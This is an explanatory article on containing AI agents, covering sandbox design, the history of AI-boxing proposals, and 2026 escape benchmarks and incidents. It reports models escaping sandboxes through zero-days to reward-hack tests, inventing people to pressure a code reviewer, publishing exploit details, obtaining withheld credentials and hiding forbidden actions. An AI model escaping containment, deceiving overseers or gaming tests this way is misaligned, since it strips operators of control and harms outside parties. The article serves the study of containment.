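# Containing an AI against its own escape: software vulnerabilities, phishing, and the defences in sandboxing and access control

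## What it means to contain an AI, and two ways containment can fail

AI containment is the practice of keeping an AI system from affecting anything outside the environment its operators chose, and of ensuring that it can be stopped. Philosophers and computer scientists first discussed it, under names such as "boxing" and "confinement", for hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. It has since become routine engineering work because developers now build agents, AI models that use tools such as a command line or a web browser and act over many steps without a human directing each one. Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes appear as bad text on a screen, an agent can mistakenly delete files or send messages to strangers.

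Containment is most clearly needed during training and testing, when an agent runs code that no person has read and nobody yet knows how capable the agent is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, sometimes by giving them deliberately dangerous tasks. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), AISI explained that testers can hardly predict which tools a model will need, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue goals its developers never intended. At the time, AISI worried mainly about accidental damage to its own computers, but it was also researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes on purpose.

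### What the walls separate

An AI is usually contained with a sandbox, a restricted computing environment where untrusted code runs apart from other systems. Sandboxes are much older than AI agents, and security researchers use them to study computer viruses. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation.

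The model itself normally runs outside the sandbox. In Inspect, the testing software that AISI built, a program outside the sandbox takes the model's request and sends the matching command in. The model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that make up the model, never enter the sandbox. So when an agent escapes, its commands can reach beyond the sandbox, but the model keeps running where it was.

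Sandboxes differ in what they put between the untrusted code and the host, the machine it runs on. A container is a lightweight sandbox. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explained that each program in a container gets its own view of the operating system and "can only see and affect itself". But all the containers on a host share the same kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices, so a flaw in the kernel can open every container on the machine. Chandramouli and colleagues were already advising operators to guard against "escape" from containers, with ordinary business software in mind.

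A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, including the kernel. Code inside it has to get past the program that runs the simulation before it can reach the host, which makes the isolation stronger than a container's. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the virtual machine has its own file system and can access only the folders that the user opened to it. The user's credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that prove the user's identity to a system) stay on the host. But customers' security teams found that the isolation also prevented their monitoring software from observing activity inside the virtual machine.

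Testers can nest a container inside a virtual machine, as AISI did for a benchmark of escape attempts in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026). A model that broke out of its container would still have to escape the hardened virtual machine around it.

AISI's guidance treats isolation from the host, isolation from the network and limits on the model's tools as separate choices, and a sandbox can be strict on one and lax on another. A sandboxed system's outbound access is the set of connections it may make to the outside. Operators often restrict this access with an allowlist, which permits only the destinations or actions listed and blocks all others. An allowlist can grant more than its writers realise. Anthropic learned from an outside researcher that files could leave Claude Cowork through an address the product needed to work. The data got out even though the sandbox had enforced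 its rule correctly.

### Two ways out

Writers on containment have long described two ways an AI might escape. It could exploit a vulnerability in the software that forms the barrier, or manipulate a person who has permission to open it.

The software route usually depends on a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software was meant to prevent. A vulnerability is called a zero-day when the software's makers do not know about it and so have no fix. The barrier can also fail without any flaw in the code if somebody misconfigures it, for instance by giving a container far more privileges than its task requires. An operator can correct a misconfiguration without waiting for anyone to repair the program. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI left their sandbox through a zero-day in the service from which they were allowed to install software, which was their only network connection.

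The human route is social engineering, which means getting access or approval by deceiving or pressuring a person. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to get a password or to make the reader open something harmful. An agent that can persuade an employee to hand over a credential or approve a request doesn't need a software flaw. Deception can also enable a technical attack. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker harms users of a piece of software by tampering with a component they trust. If volunteers review every change to that component, the attacker needs one of them to approve the harmful change. In an AISI test, also in July 2026, a model invented several people to pressure a reviewer into approving such a change, but the reviewer refused.

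The two routes complement each other because the defence against one does not stop the other. Access-control software checks whether a request carries a valid permission, but not why someone granted it, so it treats approval from a deceived administrator the same as approval from a well-informed one. A suspicious and well-trained administrator can refuse a strange request, but an attack on a faulty kernel doesn't require asking anyone. An organisation can therefore spend heavily on one defence and leave the other as weak as before. A persistent agent may well try both routes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that deception occurred in its own test because the task was hard and the agent kept looking for ways to get through, some of which involved people.

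In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher playing an attacker sent an employee what looked like a colleague's request to run some instructions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Hidden among them was an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Filters on the model's behaviour were little help because they flag actions that depart from what the user wants, and the user had entered these instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, by blocking the outbound connection and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach in the file system. The exercise is no evidence about how well an AI deceives, since a human did the deceiving.

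A technical limit of this kind solves part of the human problem, because it applies whatever the user approves. The general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. A deceived employee can then give away only the permissions that employee holds. But somebody must still hold the wider permissions, and that person is still worth deceiving.

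Asking a human to approve every action is a weaker remedy than it sounds. Claude Code at first asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic also reported that people paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw. When Anthropic added a sandbox that let the agent work freely inside fixed limits, the number of requests fell by 84%.

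### Four events that news reports run together

Press coverage in 2026 used the word "rogue" for quite different events. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described how OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, also reported that models "went rogue", but no model broke out of anything in that test.

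Escaping a sandbox means crossing a barrier that the operators intended to hold. The OpenAI models did this when they obtained direct internet access, which their sandbox did not provide.

At AISI, agents acted out of scope over an open connection. The institute had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and they used it against real people and organisations. AISI said explicitly that this was not a sandbox escape, and CyberScoop, a security news site, reported the distinction. It was still a failure of containment in the full sense, because the agents affected people far outside the exercise. After an escape, engineers have to repair the flaw that allowed it, whereas a case like AISI's requires them to ask why the connection was open and who was watching it.

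Copying itself elsewhere requires much more of a model than either. It would have to obtain its own weights, which developers guard, and then find computers able to run them. AISI has tested these abilities as separate tasks, including moving weights to another server past security measures and setting up working copies across a network of machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) showed that models can break into test machines and start a working copy there, but the Anthropic and OpenAI models in that study copied the weights of Qwen, a freely downloadable model, not their own. Researchers cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that the ability to make a copy does not in itself make a system dangerous, and that its objectives and access to tools and networks matter far more.

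An AI resists being switched off when it interferes with its operators' attempt to stop it, and it can do this even inside a secure sandbox. One argument for expecting such resistance is that a system working towards a goal will usually fail to reach the goal if someone stops it first. Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have linked this concern to the escape at OpenAI. On July 23, 2026 they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on government order, and they named the Hugging Face break-in as an example. Yet according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face made the break-in public. An off switch does help against an escaped agent, but only after somebody has noticed the escape. OpenAI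 began stopping the test runs on July 19, the day its security alert went off, when the agents had already been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week.

An observer also can't infer much about a model's motive from a sandbox escape. Many tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to such a test. The models went to extraordinary lengths to get a higher score. This is reward hacking, which means reaching a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend.

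### Why testers switch the filters off

Both OpenAI and AISI were running their models without cyber classifiers, the filters that a developer places around a model to block dangerous hacking activity, because these filters can hide what a model is able to do. A model that completes a task certainly has the ability to do it, so a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) puts it. A failure is much weaker evidence, and if a filter stopped the model halfway, the tester has learned something about the filter but very little about the model. The developer might then release a dangerous system with protections too weak for it, and an attacker who found a way round the filter could use the full ability that the test had missed.

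OpenAI tested its models without the usual classifiers to estimate the most the models could do, and used the results to decide what safeguards a release would need. AISI also switches off classifiers, by agreement with the developers, and called the practice common in testing advanced models.

The drawback is that the least restrained version of a model gets the most dangerous assignment. After the July break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the standing instructions and supporting software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The comparison changed both the instructions and the software, so it does not show how much the missing classifiers contributed. It does suggest that a test under stripped-down conditions poorly predicts how often the public version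 would misbehave, even if it measures ability well.

Evaluators can remove the filters and still monitor the model. A classifier that blocks an action spoils the measurement, but a monitor that alerts a human doesn't affect it until the human steps in. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It judged afterwards that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate in hindsight, about a kind of behaviour it now knows to look for. AISI had only general security monitoring, which detected the strange traffic after the fact. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and conceded that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as they improved.

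## The containment proposals of 2012 to 2021

Most early writing on containment came from people who had no AI that could plausibly escape. They drew on older computer security work, philosophical arguments and a few role-playing games.

The security part of these proposals dates back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, in which Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it could pass information to nobody except its caller. A customer who gives private data to somebody else's program wants an answer back without the program's owner keeping a copy. Some channels out of such a program are legitimate, such as the bill it produces, though even a bill can carry a little of the customer's data. Others are covert, meaning that nobody intended them to carry information. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

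The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011, which later authors cite as 2012). He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed creating a superintelligent machine in an environment that leaks nothing. An AI makes Lampson's problem harder because even the legitimate channel is dangerous. If the AI can talk to its operators, it may be better at persuading them than they are at resisting.

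Yampolskiy proposed restricting communication with the AI. He ranked forms of communication by how much information they let through, and looked for questions that would be safe to ask. Under the strictest option, operators ask only yes-or-no questions. One such answer is too short to contain an argument, but a long series could spell out a message, so the scheme also limits the number of answers and shuffles them before anyone reads them. An AI restricted in this way can do very little of the work that people would build it for. Yampolskiy nonetheless advised that nobody should let such an AI out under any circumstances.

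### The AI-box games

The fear behind these narrow channels was that an AI could persuade people to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had tried to demonstrate this in 2002. People kept suggesting to him that developers could seal an AI in hardware with a single text channel to its programmers, and he replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk the programmers into releasing it. When they said they could not imagine being persuaded, he offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, with them as the gatekeeper, and to pay them if they had not let him out by the end. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 in July, both let him out.

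After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to repeat it. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, and could drop out of character, but had to keep talking. The person playing the AI could not offer real money or make real threats, but decided the result of any test the gatekeeper ran on the imaginary AI, so the gatekeeper could not independently check claims. The AI player won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decided to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI was released did not count, nor did getting the gatekeeper to accept a gift that a real AI could have used to break out.

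The last rule excludes phishing, since a phishing message works when its reader does not understand what they are permitting. The game also gave one person sole authority to release the AI. A real organisation can require several people to agree, and Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants that others might try.

The players in Yudkowsky's AI-box games could reveal only the outcome. His reason was that a sceptic who read the transcript would say the argument would never have worked on them. He may be right, but the secrecy removes most of the games' value as evidence, because outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave way to something a real guard might hear or to something that only works between two people playing a game. It also prevents anyone from using the conversations to train guards. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and Yampolskiy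 judged the protocol unscientific and designed to show that confinement is impossible.

Later games went less well for the AI's side. Yudkowsky played three more after people began offering him thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two. The gatekeeper who let him out later wrote that they had tried to be indifferent to the stakes because they were curious about his methods. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins by another player, Tuxedage, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that Tuxedage then lost two games as the AI, against the people who had bid the most money to play. The sample is tiny and the players were self-selected. Still, the games show that one person can sometimes talk another into a decision they had firmly ruled out, and they are weak evidence that gatekeepers with a real reason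 to refuse do better.

### Machines that only answer questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

An oracle can still cause harm because people act on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argued in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of those answers. For example, an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions could score well by forecasting a bank run, if the forecast frightened people into starting one. It would do this through its permitted channel, without exploiting any flaw in the box.

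Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two oracle designs, one to remove the AI's motive to manipulate its readers and one to limit its means. A counterfactual oracle earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system scores it later, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. A low-bandwidth oracle can transmit very little information, for example by choosing from a short list of answers, so it has little room to manipulate anyone. Both designs restrict what people can usefully ask. For example, an automatic system can score a forecast of next month's prices but would struggle to score advice on foreign policy.

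### What a container would need

None of this explained how to build the box. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) took up that question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people at most mental tasks. Sensible developers would test such a machine before using it, but the test itself might be unsafe. Many goals would give the machine a reason to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous.

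A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) published a fuller version, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They defined containment as the barriers that stop an AI from falsifying tests or monitoring, gaining more resources, hiding dormant copies of itself in the built-in software of devices, and hacking computers on the internet. They pointed out that physically disconnecting a computer cuts off its internet access but does not protect the test results, the monitoring systems or the hardware.

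They divided the work into seven subproblems:

- threat modelling, or working out what the AI might want and be able to do;
- the trade-off between security and usability;
- the concrete mechanisms of isolation;
- the management of sensitive information;
- human factors;
- tripwires, which shut the AI down if they detect something suspicious;
- graceful degradation, which means that the system stays secure when one of its parts fails.

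Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of known vulnerabilities and found that every major sandboxing and virtual-machine product they checked had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. New flaws kept appearing at a rate that suggested many more remained. The researchers thought people could probably fix the flaws that humans are able to find, but saw no reason to believe that any of these products would hold against an intelligence greater than ours.

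They recommended layering different kinds of existing tools so that a flaw in one would not expose the whole system. An AI would have to break an inner layer before it could probe the next, and intrusion detection would give the developers a chance to notice the attempt and shut it down. They worried particularly about graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, because the software that drives them is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware. This worry applies when the AI itself runs inside the container. Developers now usually keep the model outside, which makes the sandbox simpler to build but means they must protect the model's own machines separately.

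Social engineering appears under three of the seven headings. The threat model lists it with hacking and strategic planning as an ability that could enable an escape. Under sensitive information, Babcock and colleagues suggested keeping books on psychology and negotiation, and personal details about the researchers, away from the AI. They recognised that an AI must learn about people to learn what they value, and that the same knowledge helps it manipulate them. Developers now train language models on an enormous share of published writing, which in effect gives up this secrecy.

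On human factors, Babcock and colleagues noted that only a few people need to deal with a contained AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them. But those few might face extremely clever trickery, and the AI might also get messages to people outside the group, who would not realise that a harmless-looking act such as plugging something in could matter. Some risks did not depend on the AI's cleverness, since an employee might release it out of ideological conviction, and a working prototype would attract spies. Babcock and colleagues cited the AI-box games as a reason to think the human side difficult, but added that nobody had yet studied countermeasures, or the ways an AI might get people to open a container by accident.

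Even so, they considered the human side the more advanced of the two. They saw Yampolskiy's restricted channels as encouraging progress, but found "essentially no work" on stopping an AI from hacking its way out. The progress has not carried over well to agents, because a scheme that protects operators by limiting the AI to a handful of yes-or-no answers does not protect the users of an agent that writes emails and browses the web.

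Babcock and colleagues distinguished heavy, medium and light containment by the burden each places on developers. Earlier authors had assumed a superintelligent AI and so demanded heavy containment, with measures such as shuffling the AI's yes-or-no answers or running it entirely on encrypted data. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a race to refuse these measures, because anyone who adopted them would fall behind. Medium containment imposes a moderate burden, such as constant outside supervision that the laboratory tests with drills. Light containment is cheap and convenient, and consists of virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Babcock and colleagues thought it unlikely to hold a superintelligence, but useful against weaker systems and for laboratories that might make a breakthrough before noticing it. The sandboxes that developers were using in 2025 and 2026 are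 mostly light containment.

Babcock and colleagues also distinguished technical tripwires, which react to events such as a program modifying itself, from semantic ones, which react to what the AI is thinking or planning. In 2017 they thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, since nobody knew what algorithms an AGI would use. Language models that write out their reasoning have since made a version of them practical, such as the monitors that OpenAI did not use in its July 2026 tests. Babcock and colleagues also warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to raise too many false alarms.

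### A way to buy time

Hardly anyone in this literature thought containment would be enough. Babcock and colleagues said outright that it is not a long-term solution. They wanted to use it while developing systems with better safety properties, such as value learning, in which an AI learns what people value and acts on it, and corrigibility, in which an AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist. An AI with both properties would not need a container, but developers rarely get software right at the first attempt, so they need one for the attempts that go wrong.

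This makes containment a supplement to alignment, which means giving an AI goals that fit what people want. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy likewise thought secure confinement was unlikely to last, and hoped his protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. Turchin (2021) considered confinement a poor safeguard by itself, but argued that it could stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure. He based his model on the successive levels of defence in nuclear power plants, and his levels began with the design of the AI itself. Yampolskiy (2022) was later more pessimistic, holding that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method.

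Proponents of containment as a supplement described a weakness in their own argument. A container gives developers more time only if they learn something true from the tests they run in it, and a machine with a reason to escape also has a reason to behave well while they are watching.

### The argument that containment is incomputable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, went further and argued that total containment is impossible in principle. Their proof rests on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a procedure that could always predict whether a program will cause harm could also solve the halting problem, so no such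 procedure can exist.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always says correctly whether program R, run on input D, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), that first runs T on I and, if that ever finishes, runs a routine that is certain to harm people in a finite time.
3. Running T cannot hurt anyone, because the proof treats T as an abstract machine with no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm(T, I) therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise never does.
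4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm with the input (T, I). The answer "yes" means that T halts, and "no" means that it runs forever.
5. Harm would thus solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then used Harm to define a controller that stops R from running on D if Harm returns "yes" and lets it run if Harm returns "no". They assumed that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it could perform at least one harmful operation. Under those assumptions, no single algorithm can contain the machine correctly in every case.

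The proof is valid, but it rules out only a controller that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. It does not rule out a more cautious controller that allows only programs it can establish to be safe and stops the rest, including many harmless ones. At the extreme, a controller that stops every program never lets a harmful one run. Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero. Their theorem allows for all the remaining errors to be false alarms.

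The theorem also concerns arbitrary programs, an objection that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) raised within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traced the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and observed that engineers reason successfully about particular programs every day. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers could, in principle, build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

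Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They argued that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. To show how hard prediction can be, they cited "busy beavers", tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. In 2021 mathematicians had still not settled the case of machines with only five internal states. A group of volunteers settled it in 2024, which illustrates CSER's point that a problem with no general solution can still have solvable cases. CSER granted, however, that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice, and present-day agents do write and run code that nobody has checked.

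That difficulty counts in favour of sandboxes. If nobody can reliably tell by inspection what a piece of code will do, it makes sense to limit what the code can reach, and a barrier does this without anyone having to predict its behaviour. The proof itself relies on such a barrier in its third step, where T is harmless because it has no contact with the world. The harm comes only from an operation that the proof lets the program perform, and a container is meant to remove such operations. Computability theory cannot show whether an actual container will succeed, because that depends on flaws in particular software and on the people who control access to it.

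## Tests in which models were told to break out of a sandbox

The most direct way to test a sandbox is to put a capable model inside and tell it to escape. Testers did this several times in 2026. These tests measure the model's ability to escape, since it has been told to try. They provide little evidence of whether the same model would leave a sandbox without being told to, so Anthropic built a separate test for that.

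### SandboxEscapeBench

Researchers from the University of Oxford and AISI built SandboxEscapeBench, the first systematic test of container escape by AI agents, and AISI released it in March 2026. Security researchers had already catalogued more than 200 weaknesses in container software, but *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that nobody had measured whether AI agents could find and use them. There had been at least one warning, in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured service on the machine hosting a capture-the-flag test and used it to read protected files.

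The benchmark has 18 scenarios across three layers of container software. Four concern orchestration, the software that manages many containers across a group of machines. Eight concern the runtime, which starts each container and applies its restrictions, and six concern the kernel that containers share with their host. The researchers built each scenario around a known weakness, either a misconfiguration or a documented software flaw. They left out attacks on hardware, attacks on the applications inside a container, and attempts to persuade the operators.

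Security experts rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long they would take a professional with experience of container escapes. The two easiest levels take less than half an hour. AISI estimated one to two hours for the hardest.

Each agent received a command line inside a container and had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from the host. The researchers told it that it was in a container and should escape, but not which weakness they had left for it. Nobody monitored the agent or tried to stop it, so Marchand and colleagues warned against reading the results as the chance of a successful attack on a well-defended system.

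The "host" in these tests was itself a virtual machine with no known weaknesses. During development, models still found four routes to the hidden text that the designers had not intended. Some used default login details that the designers had forgotten to change, and another used a kernel flaw that belonged to a different scenario. The researchers closed these routes and then read the records of successful escapes to check for others. Developers who set up a container in a hurry probably leave more such gaps than these sandboxing specialists did.

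In the first round, each model made five attempts at each scenario. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, though a later part of the paper gives 56% for Opus. Among smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of attempts and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, in 16%.

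The leading models did well on the two easiest levels, which consist largely of misconfigurations that also occur in real developers' tools. At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, but there were so few attempts that the true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 56%. No model solved anything at levels 4 or 5.

The success rate also rose roughly logarithmically with the number of tokens the testers paid for, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. A tester who stops early may therefore wrongly conclude that a model can't escape. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a great many. The trend holds only for the scenarios taken together, and a model may make no visible progress on a particular flaw until it suddenly succeeds.

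In some attempts, the researchers told the model what the weakness was, to separate the skill of finding it from the skill of using it. With small token budgets, this helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a lot. With larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus's success on hard scenarios but hardly changed GPT-5's. Marchand and colleagues suspected that GPT-5 learned useful things by exploring its surroundings, and that a hint made it stop too soon.

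The scores also depend on how willing each model was to try, even though all of them were clearly told to escape. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its attempts, far less often than the older GPT-5. It refused four of the 18 scenarios at the start, and in 92% of its failures it stopped working before its tokens ran out. Opus 4.5 never gave up early. Marchand and colleagues suggested that changes in training might have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but reluctance may explain some of the gap.

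### Two months later

The results were out of date within two months of publication, when the researchers tested newer models with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, solved every scenario, including the hardest, at least once in five attempts. Its average success rate, a stricter measure, was about 84%, with 14 failed attempts across all scenarios.

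In all 14 failures, the model crashed its own sandbox while trying to break out and could no longer run commands. Crashes also accounted for about half to two-thirds of the failures of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Marchand and colleagues counted a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. This is reasonable if someone is watching for crashes, but it also means that the benchmark can no longer measure how much the strongest models are improving.

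Known weaknesses were enough for all of these escapes. The researchers built the benchmark from them so they could compare models on a fixed set of problems, and AISI confirmed that every successful breakout in the first round used a weakness that was already public. An operator could in principle have prevented the escapes by configuring the container carefully and installing updates promptly. Marchand and colleagues still advised developers to treat an ordinary container as insufficient by default and to add stronger isolation.

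### What Claude Mythos Preview was told to do

Mythos Preview was also the subject of the year's most widely repeated escape story. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test of an earlier version that the company's staff were already using. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox and find a way to message the researcher running the test. Some news reports wrongly presented the whole escape as the model's own idea.

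The model did both. The sandbox was supposed to allow access to only a few approved services, but the model developed a "moderately sophisticated multi-step exploit" that gave it broad internet access. The researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email.

The model then posted details of its exploit on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. Anthropic called this an "unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success". The posting could have done lasting harm, since anyone who found the details might have used them before Anthropic repaired the weakness. It is less clear whether the model's wider internet access went beyond the assignment. Anthropic listed it among the "additional, more concerning actions" that followed the escape, but the assignment required some outside connection because the model had to send a message to the researcher.

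The model did not escape from Anthropic altogether. Its weights were on a separate, better-protected system, and the test did not show that the model could reach them or the company's internal services.

Outside testers who had an early version of the model found it highly capable of escaping through known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. In a harder test, it found no new way out of a properly configured and up-to-date sandbox. This result supports the advice to configure and update containers carefully, but the evidence is limited because the model's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. Anthropic also reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers with very little human guidance. Three months later, OpenAI's models left their sandbox through a zero-day that nobody had asked them to look for.

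Earlier versions of Mythos Preview had also broken rules during ordinary work at Anthropic, without being asked to escape. They searched for credentials, tried to get around sandboxes and tried to give themselves more permissions. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld, and occasionally they carried on after the surrounding software had warned them to stop. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, they did something they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it.

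After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the models had been trying to finish their users' tasks by unacceptable means rather than pursuing a hidden goal. It saw no equally severe cases in the final version. But it admitted it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. Its automated tests had missed the problem partly because they did not imitate long working sessions on networked computers well.

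Anthropic considered Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model so far and probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

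### A network with no planted way in

By December 2026 AISI had a harder test, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that people or models attack for practice or measurement. Breaking into a network is different from leaving a sandbox, but the skill matters for containment because an agent that gets out of its sandbox may well end up on a company's network. Only that network's defences would then keep it from the company's other machines.

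In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's design had gone through a security review.

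OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

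AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Thesis9 concluded that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. The head start makes it hard to know how the models would have done from the intended starting point, but it can hardly explain the whole result if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed.

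The lack of safeguards and defenders is a weaker objection when the question is containment. OpenAI's July tests also ran without cyber classifiers or the monitors that read its models' reasoning, so a model under test may face conditions similar to those in Zero Energy.

The Zero Energy range also tested whether models could find routes that its designers had not planned. SandboxEscapeBench could not test this, because each of its scenarios contained a weakness that the designers had chosen and knew how to exploit. An unplanned route need not involve a zero-day, since an attacker can sometimes combine several minor mistakes in a network's setup. But operators can't fix a weakness they don't know about, so a checklist of known problems protects less well against these models than it did against those of early 2026.

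OpenAI had already raised its estimate of the danger before Astra's release, saying that it could not rule out "Critical", its highest category of hacking ability. This category covers a model that can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, or produce working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

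### Leaving when nobody has asked

Anthropic's Siren tests whether models escape a sandbox without being told to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes it as giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish.

According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, Siren uses 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The task is ordinary system maintenance, and the bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task may be worded to stress urgency or encourage searching, but the model is never told to leave the sandbox or given permission to use anything outside it. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards of its finished products and placed each weakened sandbox inside a stronger one.

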